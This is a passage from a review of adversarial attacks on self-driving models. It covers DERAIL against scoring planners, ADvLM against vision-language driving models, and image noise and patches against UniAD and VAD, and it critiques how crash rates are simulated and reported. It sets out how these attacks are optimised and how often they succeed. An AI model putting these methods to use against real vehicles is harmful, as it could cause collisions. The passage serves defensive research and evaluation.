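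This reasoning applies less well to bends, where the car leaves its lane if it just fails to turn. The GPS rule still protected TCP in the right turn, but a model without such a rule would be more vulnerable there than on a straight road.

### When a safety rule causes harm

A rule that overrides the model can also override a correct decision. Suppose a lorry blocks the lane and the model plans to pass it by moving 3 m sideways over the next 10 m, a direction of about 17°. With the simplified 10° limit, the rule would reject the manoeuvre and steer towards a GPS target beyond the lorry. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPS rules caused driving errors without any attack.

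The rule also makes the car depend more on GPS. If the estimated position is off by 3 m sideways, a target 10 m straight ahead appears 17° to the side. The model may detect the lane correctly, but the rule would steer the car out of it. Wong and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not alter the GPS signal, so their tests don't cover this case.

InterFuser's controller made the car drive slowly and stop unnecessarily even in normal driving. In the one run without an attack, the car ran out of time after 74% of the route. It finished the route in 16 of the 18 attacked runs, but in 13 of those it hit something or ran a red light. Some of the attacks may have made the car less cautious, but with only one normal run for comparison, the difference could also be chance.

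An attack detector creates a similar problem if the car stops when the alarm goes off, as Sahu and colleagues suggest it could. An attacker could then block traffic just by triggering the alarm. Slowing down or relying more on lidar might be safer, but Sahu and colleagues did not connect their detector to a car's controls. Neither they nor Wong and colleagues report normal drives with the safety rules turned off, so it is unclear how much the rules reduce safety when nobody is attacking.

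## How vulnerable are newer models that perceive, forecast and plan together?

Small changes to the camera images can make newer driving models plan paths that leave the road or hit another car. Most of this evidence comes from tests on recorded data in which the attacker can edit the images, so it is better evidence of weaknesses in the models than of crashes someone could cause from the roadside. Even with unaltered images, these models can crash if another vehicle drives aggressively.

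### Memory and checks in three designs

UniAD and VAD are jointly trained models. UniAD has stages for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy forecasting (predicting which parts of the road others will occupy) and planning. These stages pass learned vectors to each other. UniAD keeps a vector for each tracked object from one image to the next, along with features from earlier images. VAD also reuses earlier features, but its stages are less clearly separated.

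After planning a path, UniAD adjusts it to avoid places it forecasts will be occupied, a step that VAD lacks. This is only a partial safeguard because the forecast depends on the same camera images as the path.

DiffusionDrive is a generative planner. It starts from 20 typical paths and adapts them to the current scene with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It then scores the paths and follows the highest-scoring one without any further check. In the attack tests below, it received only the latest images from three cameras and the car's own motion. With no memory of earlier images, it can't carry forward an error from one of them, but it also loses track of any car that disappears from view.

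The third design uses a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the usual structure. A vision encoder converts images into input for a language model, which also receives a written instruction, and a final step converts the output into an answer or a driving action. Models differ in memory, with Dolphins taking a short series of video frames and DriveLM taking single images. Such a model can explain its decision in words, but the explanation relies on the same images, so it is not an independent check.

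### Noise inside UniAD and VAD

An attacker with full access to a jointly trained model can alter the camera images or the vectors passed between its stages. Changing the vectors requires access to the running software, so this is mainly useful for finding weak points and training against them.

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MA2T, a training method that adds noise to the input of each of UniAD's five stages. MA2T targets the total error of all the stages, whereas ordinary adversarial training of a single stage would target only that stage's error.

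The training also changes how much each stage counts. Every 100 batches of data, the computer compares how fast the stages' errors are falling and calculates a value α for each stage, which is higher if its error is falling more slowly than the others'. The stage's new weight is

new weight = 0.2 · (old weight) + 0.8 · α

This stops the training from concentrating on stages that are already improving quickly.

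The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next 3 seconds of recorded nuScenes data. Both attacks change only the camera images. PGD repeatedly adjusts the images along the gradient, and AutoAttack combines several strong methods. The middle column gives the average result for four conventional kinds of adversarial training.

| Model and attack | Standard training | Conventional adversarial training | MA2T |
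|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, none | 1.08 | 1.42 | 1.28 |
| UniAD, PGD | 2.43 | 2.10 | 1.72 |
| UniAD, AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.42 | 1.78 |
| VAD, none | 0.73 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| VAD, PGD | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.89 |
| VAD, AutoAttack | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.24 |

Training with MA2T helps UniAD considerably under attack, although it makes UniAD less accurate when there is no attack. For VAD, the harm seems to outweigh the benefit, because the error without an attack rises by 35 cm while the error under attack falls by at most 11 cm. Zhang and colleagues claim an improvement of 58 cm for VAD, which doesn't match their table. Oddly, VAD trained with MA2T also does better under the PGD attack than without any attack, so either the attack was weak or one of the figures is wrong.

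The link between tracking and motion forecasting appears to be UniAD's weakest point. Adding noise to this link during training made the model more robust than adding it at any other single place, and leaving out this link did the most harm when the researchers added noise at all places but one. This fits the earlier finding that a small tracking error can become a much larger forecasting error.

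An attacker may not need access to UniAD to attack it. Image noise computed on VAD raised UniAD's error from 1.08 to 2.12 m. But noise computed on UniAD hardly affected VAD, whose error rose from 0.73 to 0.76 m.

These distances are hard to convert into crashes. UniAD's average error without an attack would already put a car over the lane line if it were all sideways, but, as with trajectory forecasts, the average doesn't show the direction. A collision rate would be more informative. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) gives a rate of 0.71% for UniAD's paths at 3 seconds on recorded data without an attack. Zhang and colleagues measured planning by distance, however, so their results include no comparable rate before and after training. They report that MA2T also made driving more robust in closed loop in CARLA.

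### Making the wrong path win

A planner that scores candidate paths can switch abruptly from one to another. Suppose one path stays in the lane and scores 2.0, while another moves 3 m to the left and scores 1.9. If an attack lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06, the planner switches to the path 3 m to the left.

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, exploit this with an attack called DERAIL. The attacker has white-box access to the planner. In the digital version, the attacker intercepts the front camera's feed and changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which is hard for a person to see.

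The jump itself gives no gradient to follow, since a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice unchanged. DERAIL therefore replaces the chosen path with a weighted average of all candidates during the optimisation:

average path = Σ softmax(β · score of v) · (path v)

Softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and a larger β gives more weight to the highest score. With β = 1, the two paths in the example have weights of about 0.52 and 0.48, so the average path is 1.4 m to the left. The attacker can move this average gradually until the planner's actual choice changes.

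DERAIL moves the average path towards three kinds of bad driving: going straight ahead fast regardless of other cars, moving far to one side, and braking suddenly. It doesn't require knowledge of the correct path. Targeting these behaviours worked much better than just disturbing the model. An attack that changed DiffusionDrive's image features as much as possible left its collision rate at 1%, while DERAIL raised it to 38%.

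The researchers tested DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS, a planner that scores thousands of stored paths. They used recorded scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. The table gives the share of scenes in which the chosen path led to a collision that was the car's fault, and the share in which the path left the drivable area.

| Planner | Candidate paths | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, DERAIL | Off the road, no attack | Off the road, DERAIL |
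|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 1.0% | 38.4% | 2.0% | 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11.3% | 50.7% | 3.5% | 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 9.5% | 45.0% | 0.4% | 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 7.9% | 25.8% | 1.0% | 10.5% |

The paper's conclusion mislabels GTRS-DP's 60.4% off-road rate as the highest collision rate. The paper also claims 100% success, but it counts any drop in a scene's driving score as a success, so that figure may include attacks that lowered the score only slightly.

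GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense score each path partly by predicting whether it will lead to a collision or stay on the road. These predictions use the same image features as the rest of the model, so an attack can corrupt them too. GTRS-Dense was still the most robust of the four. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend checking the planner's chosen path with a geometric method rather than a learned one. This check would need the obstacles' positions, so it would probably work best with data from a sensor the attacker hasn't altered, such as lidar.

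The paper's mathematical argument for the weakness is less convincing than its experiments. If an attack can change each path's score by at most s, the model's choice can change only when another path's score is within 2s of the chosen one's. The paper says that a large enough change to the features will switch the path, but the derivation shows only that a smaller change can't.

### From a bad path to a crash

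NAVSIM simulates how a car would follow one planned path and checks the result against recorded traffic. The other road users don't react, and the car receives no new images from its changed position. A collision rate of 38% therefore means 38% of the chosen paths would cause a collision if the car kept following them. A real car would plan again a fraction of a second later, which might prevent some of these collisions, as it seemed to in the AdvDO tests.

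To keep the car on a bad path, the attacker would have to fool several plans in a row. Computing DERAIL's image change takes 1 to 2 seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 m in that time. But the attacker can prepare one change in advance and add it to every image. In a smaller set of scenes, this raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 0.9% to 34.7%, compared with 44.3% when the researchers computed a new change for each image. The attack could therefore keep working as the car replans, but only if the attacker controls the camera feed.

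A patch on another vehicle would be more practical. Bouzidi and colleagues simulated this by pasting a patch onto the image of the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 m away. The patch was half the height and width of the vehicle's bounding box. The table gives the collision rates.

| Planner | No patch | Random pattern | DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
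| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The patches are clearly weaker than changes to the whole image, and they barely affected two of the planners. Even these rates may be too high for an unfamiliar road, because the researchers optimised a separate patch for each recorded drive and tested it on scenes from the same drive. They also never printed a patch or filmed one.

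An attacker without the planner's parameters would do even worse. Changes that the researchers optimised for DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on the GTRS planners, and vice versa. The two designs use different image encoders and resolutions. Some of the effect carried over between GTRS versions, which share an encoder. A change optimised for GTRS-DP raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 6.3% to 10.1%.

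Simple image filters partly protected DiffusionDrive. Smoothing the images reduced its collision rate under the digital attack from 44% to 27%, but none of the three filters in the study helped the GTRS planners much.

### Models that answer in words

An attack on a vision-language model has to work with different wordings of the same instruction. An image change optimised for "turn left at the intersection" may fail when the driver says "turn left ahead". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, designed an attack called ADvLM to address this. They used another language model to write several versions of each instruction, then optimised one image change to work with all of them. For models that take video, they also chose frames in which the model's attention differed most, so that the change would work throughout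 the scene.

The researchers tested text answers and vehicle motion separately. In the table, higher answer scores and lower infraction rates are better. All the results are for white-box attacks.

| Model and test | Measure | No attack | ADvLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, recorded scenes | Answer score | 56.6 | 39.6 |
| Dolphins, recorded scenes | Answer score | 42.6 | 33.0 |
| LMDrive, CARLA | Rate of hitting vehicles | 0.83 | 2.95 |
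| LMDrive, CARLA | Rate of leaving the road | 1.44 | 5.19 |
| Dolphins, real vehicle | Runs that left the route | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A lower answer score doesn't necessarily mean worse driving, because a car could get the weather wrong and still stop for a pedestrian. The Dolphins test includes questions about the weather and the time of day, and scores on the weather questions had one of the largest drops, from 48.8 to 31.1.

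The effect of these attacks depends heavily on how the instruction is worded. When the researchers averaged DriveLM's results over five versions of each instruction, ADvLM lowered the answer score by 6.6 points, compared with 17 for a single wording. Ordinary PGD lowered it by 1.7 points, compared with 14.1. ADvLM therefore keeps more of its effect than PGD when the wording changes, but it still loses more than half.

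The CARLA results are stronger evidence that the attack changes driving, because LMDrive controlled the car in closed loop and the figures are averages of five runs. In one drive, the car veered towards a petrol station. ADvLM made LMDrive leave the road as often as ordinary PGD did, but it caused about twice as many collisions with other vehicles.

In the real-vehicle test, Dolphins received the instruction "go straight", and software converted its response into a vehicle command. A difference of seven runs with deviations to none would be very unlikely to arise by chance (about 0.3% by Fisher's exact test). Only two of the seven deviations triggered a warning and braking within half a second, so any safeguard the vehicle had usually reacted late or not at all.

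Zhang and colleagues used a physical vehicle, but they added the noise digitally to its camera's output while it was driving. To do this, an attacker would need access to the car's software or to the connection from its camera. Since the noise was added after the camera captured the images, the model more likely failed to recognise important features of the road. Zhang and colleagues instead say that the camera failed to capture them.

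Evidence that attacks placed in the scene work is weaker. SimLingo, the driving model in the pedestrian-shirt tests, also uses a language model, but those tests did not clearly show that the attack pattern caused its stops.

### Hostile traffic

A driving model can also fail by making a bad decision in a situation it perceives correctly. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Driving in Corner Case* by exposing UniAD and VAD to hostile drivers without attacking the camera images.

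Each test has two drives through the same stretch of recorded traffic. In the first, the other vehicles move as they did in the recording, and the computer stores the path of the tested car. A prediction model then suggests 32 paths that one of the other vehicles could take. The computer gives each a score:

score = p · c^a · e^(−b · J)

Here p is the path's probability according to the prediction model, J measures how abruptly the acceleration changes, and a and b are weights. c is higher if the path would lead to a collision with the tested car sooner. In the second drive, the hostile vehicle follows the path with the highest score. It might cut in, brake suddenly or cross the tested car's route at a junction.

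UniAD and VAD were trained on real images, so an image generator turns the simulated traffic into realistic camera views. The test runs in closed loop, and the models plan twice a second. The table gives the results for about 500 stretches of traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

| Measure | UniAD, normal | UniAD, hostile | VAD, normal | VAD, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretches completed | 86.7% | 39.8% | 80.6% | 40.8% |
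| Average share of route completed | 90.5% | 67.9% | 84.8% | 64.8% |
| Score for staying on the road | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The cars stayed on the road as well as before, so the hostile vehicle did not disrupt their driving in general. In one example, UniAD planned a path that began to avoid the hostile vehicle but still hit it, which suggests that UniAD detected the vehicle but reacted too late or too weakly. VAD took no action to avoid the collision, which could be a failure of either perception or planning.

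Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the interaction with the hostile vehicle rather than to the quality of the generated images. Both models drove fairly well on generated images in normal traffic, which partly supports this explanation. But UniAD's detection score was only 18.5 on generated images, compared with 37.9 on real ones, and poor detection might matter little until another car suddenly cuts in. The researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether UniAD was tracking the hostile car correctly before each crash.

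It is also unclear how many of these crashes a good driver could have avoided. The computer chooses a path that would hit the tested car, and a model that plans only every half second may react late. Testing a human driver or a simple rule-based planner in the same scenes would help show how many crashes were avoidable. VAD also has trouble without hostile traffic. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* reports a driving score of only 30.3 out of 100 for VAD on long CARLA routes.

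The cause of a failure determines which defence could help. Training on altered images, as in MA2T, makes a model less sensitive to misleading input, but doesn't prepare it for a car that actually cuts in. Handling that would require training on such encounters, or a separate emergency brake that reacts faster than the model.

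## How far can simulated crash rates be trusted?

A simulated crash rate can show that a particular error makes a particular driving system crash. It is much weaker evidence of how often an attack would work on a real road. Many published rates come from ten runs on one simulated road, and more of the simplifications in these tests exaggerate the danger than understate it.

### Four kinds of test

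Shen and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the evaluations they surveyed measured any effect on driving, while nearly all studies of attacks on drones measured the effect on the whole drone. One reason is cost, since they put the price of a research vehicle at about $250,000, and most attacks on self-driving cars aim to cause accidents.

| Test | Camera images | Does the car's driving change its next input? |
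|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Real | No |
| Measured detection rates in a simulator | Real, but filmed beforehand | Only through the distance to the object |
| Patch rendered in a simulator | Simulated | Yes |
| Physical vehicle | Real | Yes |

Replay can show that an attack changes a model's output on real images, but not whether the car would recover.

For stop signs, Wang and colleagues used measured detection rates, which include the effects of a real printer and camera. But the miss rate depends only on distance, so it stays the same if the simulated car approaches the sign at a different angle or in different light.

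A test with a rendered patch, like those by Wong and colleagues, includes the full feedback between driving and perception, but the images are artificial. A test with a physical vehicle has the same feedback and real images, but usually consists of few runs, at low speed and in one place.

### Robots and full-size cars

In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) used two small robot cars at an intersection. The attacking car, which had to give way to the other, carried a 7-inch screen on its side. The screen showed a pattern designed to make the other car's detector mistake a harmless traffic sign for a stop sign, so that it would stop and let the attacking car through.

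The pattern was on a screen on the attacking car, not on the sign. The researchers optimised it to produce a confident "stop sign" box that overlapped the real sign's box, so that the false sign would match an object in the lidar data. They prepared three patterns for different distances, and the screen switched between them as the cars moved.

The evaluation covered about 1,000 frames for each kind of sign. The switching patterns succeeded in 18% to 40% of frames, a single fixed pattern in 15% to 30%, and printed patterns in 1% to 3%. Without a pattern, there were no false stop signs.

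These rates are per frame and don't measure how often the car stops wrongly. If the car needed three false detections in a row and frames were independent, a 40% rate would produce a false sign within 20 frames about 56% of the time, an 18% rate about 8% of the time, and a 2% rate about once in 7,000 attempts.

Full-size tests are harder to run. Shen and colleagues list three studies up to 2021 in which driving software controlled a real vehicle during an attack, and in one of them it controlled only the steering. The later outdoor trials by Ma and colleagues (2025) and Wu and colleagues (2026) measured tracking or detection, not braking. In the 2024 test of the Dolphins model, the vehicle left its route, but the researchers had added the noise digitally. The test is therefore evidence that disrupted perception can change driving, but not that an object on the road can disrupt perception.

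### Does the simulator match the road?

Shen and colleagues checked their simulator against 20 real drives towards a stop sign with the ShapeShifter pattern, on a dead-end road they had reserved. They built a similar road in the simulator and compared the detection results. The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, which they consider good enough for testing this kind of attack.

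A correlation shows whether two sets of results rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If the simulated detector always found the sign 20 percentage points more often than the real one, the correlation could still be perfect. Detection also tends to improve as the car gets closer to the sign, both on the road and in the simulator, and this alone could produce a fairly high correlation. Comparing the simulated and real miss rates just before the braking distance would be more useful.

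Lighting can determine whether an attack works. Chahe and colleagues used a small neural network to imitate how the screen's colours looked through the camera. Without the network, their patterns still worked in simulation, but the success rate on the real screen fell to zero. Wong and colleagues ran their tests without lighting effects on the patches, so their results probably overstate how well the patches would work outdoors.

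In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured another gap between simulated and real images. They rebuilt 15 intersections in Beijing inside CARLA, using maps, satellite images and recordings from roadside cameras. A vehicle detector trained on the simulated images scored 0.632 on other simulated images but 0.129 on real ones from nuScenes. The same kind of detector trained on nuScenes scored 0.591 on that dataset.

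Yu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to differences in cameras and image processing. They note that detectors also lose accuracy when moved between two real cars with different sensors. The drop suggests that attacks optimised on a model trained in simulation may work differently on a real car, whose model may rely on different features. It doesn't show whether the attacks would become weaker or stronger. The PASS tests had the opposite mismatch, with detectors trained on photographs and tested on simulated images.

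### What ten runs can establish

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For zero crashes in n independent runs, the upper limit is the rate p at which a result of zero would have a probability of only 2.5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With ten runs, p is 0.31. The table applies the same method, called the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval, to other results.

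| Share of runs with a crash | 95% interval, 10 runs | 95% interval, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–31% | 0–4% |
| 10% | 0.3–45% | 5–18% |
| 50% | 19–81% | 40–60% |
| 80% | 44–97% | 71–87% |
| 100% | 69–100% | 96–100% |

Wang and colleagues found no violations with the original stop-sign attacks in ten runs for each combination of attack, detector and speed. With so few runs, the true rate for any single combination could be up to about 31%. Across all 15 combinations, there were no violations in 150 runs, which puts the average rate at no more than about 2.4%. The data therefore support their general conclusion much more strongly than a conclusion about any one combination.

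Differences between cells need similar care. By Fisher's exact test, an attack must succeed in at least five of ten runs to differ significantly from zero in ten at the 5% level. The redesigned patches' rates of 80% and 100% are well above that threshold. Their rates of 10% and 40% at 25 mph could each be due to chance, taken alone.

Wong and colleagues stopped the car in all three trials, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 29%. Showing that a crash rate is below 5% takes 72 runs without a crash, and showing it is below 1% takes nearly 370.

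These intervals cover only the variation between runs. In the stop-sign tests, only the car's starting position and the random choice of dropped detections varied. The road, the weather and the measured miss rates stayed the same. A thousand more runs would give a very precise rate for that set-up but no information about other roads.

### Which way do the simplifications push the result?

Dropping detections independently can bias the result in either direction. Real misses cluster, so dropping detections independently understates an attacker's chance of deleting an existing track. It also breaks up runs of correct detections, so it overstates the chance of keeping a new track from forming. In the earlier example, a detector that independently found a sign in half the frames gave the tracker six detections in a row only 29% of the time. That figure rises to about 91% if each frame has a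 90% chance of repeating the previous frame's result.

Simulations that use old detectors probably overstate the danger to current cars, at least for attacks on signs, because newer detectors have a longer range, which gives the tracker more time. The effect of an old simulator is harder to predict. Its crude images may make the detector less sure of real objects, which helps an attacker, but they may also blur the fine details of a patch, which weakens the attack.

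Testing on only one road can also bias the results in either direction. Wang and colleagues used one map on a sunny day at noon and argue that their attacks don't depend on the map or the time. But a car coming round a bend sees a sign later and has fewer frames to confirm it, so tests on a straight road with a clear view may understate the effect of hiding attacks. For steering attacks, the result depends on where the next GPS target is.

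Crash rates also depend on the traffic situation researchers choose, which can matter more than the attack. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues tested the planner DiffusionDrive in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that generates realistic camera images of impending collisions. Without any attack on the images, the planner crashed in 7% of drives with a stationary obstacle, 50% with a vehicle approaching from the side and 57% with an oncoming vehicle.

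The overall crash rate is 37.5% if the three categories are weighted equally and 29% if every drive is. Both figures overstate how often a car would crash in everyday driving, because the tests are built around dangerous interactions. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that these make up less than 0.03% of driving time.

Their results also show why an attack study needs to run the same drives without the attack. In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions, its detector had found the other vehicle. A vehicle counts as found if the detector picked it up in at least half of the possible cases between 5 and 35 m. The share is 98% with a threshold of 30%, and 89% with a threshold of 70%. The measure doesn't check whether the planner received the right speed, so some of these crashes could still start with a perception error. But if an attacked car crashes in a similar situation, the attack may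 not be the cause.

Simulations that leave out safeguards such as radar-based emergency braking generally overstate collisions, though a human driver is a weaker safeguard than one might hope. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph should start braking gently 26 m before a stop line but doesn't, and the driver notices immediately. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, about 6 m remain. Braking at 6 m/s², the car crosses the line at about 23 mph.

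Replayed traffic also adds collisions, especially after false stops. Yu and colleagues show an unattacked drive in which the driving model VAD accelerated too slowly and the vehicle behind, which could not react, hit it. They chose replay because models of reactive drivers can behave erratically at busy intersections, so replacing the recordings would introduce other errors.

### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

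Replay is much easier to run than closed-loop simulation, so it would be useful if replay scores predicted closed-loop results. Yu and colleagues trained five driving models on 400 of their reconstructed scenes, then tested them on separate scenes in both replay and closed loop. For replay, they measured open-loop error in the usual way, as distance from the recorded path. A closed-loop drive succeeded if the car finished the route in time without a collision or traffic violation.

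| Model | Open-loop error | Closed-loop success | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35% | 62.3 |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 30% | 61.0 |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% | 77.6 |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10% | 48.5 |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1% | 29.0 |

The open-loop error separates the two weakest models from the rest, but among the best three it ranks the model that drives best last. The ranking may not hold for fully trained versions, because the researchers shortened UniAD's training to save computing time.

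They also saved UniAD at several points during training and tested each version. The open-loop error hardly changed and didn't follow the closed-loop results. The open-loop collision rate followed them but fluctuated much more. This suggests that counting planned collisions is more informative for attack studies than measuring how far the path moved, provided there are enough scenes to average out the noise.

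Seyam and colleagues found a case where even the collision rate is misleading. They retrained two planners on different sets of 50 generated scenes, then tested them in closed loop on NeuroNCAP and in open loop on Challenger. Challenger is a set of generated videos in which another vehicle cuts in or comes dangerously close. The Challenger-style training scenes come from the same generator as the Challenger test. The planner-specific scenes contain a vehicle whose path the researchers optimised to hit the car driven by that planner, and a safe escape path for the planner to learn.

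| Training scenes | SparseDrive, open loop | SparseDrive, closed loop | DiffusionDrive, open loop | DiffusionDrive, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1.00% | 28.0% | 1.67% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from small deviations | 0.94% | 23.8% | 0.86% | 34.7% |
| Scripted obstacles | 0.91% | 17.9% | 0.78% | 34.3% |
| Challenger-style | 0.87% | 19.1% | 0.63% | 38.8% |
| Planner-specific | 0.86% | 12.2% | 1.02% | 19.2% |

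Training DiffusionDrive on the Challenger-style scenes cut its open-loop collision rate by more than half but did not improve its closed-loop rate. Training it on the planner-specific scenes halved the closed-loop rate but gave the worst open-loop result of the four training sets. The open-loop and closed-loop results differ partly because the recorded car in Challenger passes close to the other vehicle without reacting. A planner can score well in open-loop tests by copying that path, although evading would be safer.

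Seyam and colleagues conclude that open-loop scores don't track closed-loop safety for these planners. That is too strong for SparseDrive. Ranking the training sets by its collision rate gives almost the same order in both tests, although the open-loop differences are tiny. Agreement between the tests seems to depend on the planner, so it shouldn't be assumed. Neither study used patches or altered images, so it remains unclear how well the two kinds of test agree for perception attacks.

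### What should a study report?

Shen and colleagues argue that system-level results are comparable only if studies use the same scenario and calculate the measure in the same way. A report should therefore state at least the road, speed, weather and light, along with the tracker settings and braking limit, which Wang and colleagues showed can change the outcome. It should count false stops, rule violations and collisions separately. It should also record how far the car goes past the stop line, as Shen and colleagues do, to distinguish a late stop from no stop.

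Every simulated drive with an attack needs a matching drive without it, and preferably one with a harmless pattern of the same size. Results should include the number of runs and an uncertainty interval, not only a percentage. Seyam and colleagues repeated each training run three times, reported the spread and checked that normal driving had not become worse. They also list their reliance on one closed-loop simulator as a limitation, which a second simulator or a short physical test would address.

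Other groups also need to be able to repeat the work. In a survey by Shen and colleagues, at most seven of 34 papers from security conferences came with source code, as did only one of 12 studies of attacks on sensors. They ask researchers to share circuit diagrams, parts lists and detailed procedures for attacks that need hardware, and the code that imitates the attack in simulation. They also recommend testing defences against an attacker who knows how the defence works, which only three of the eight defence papers in the survey did.
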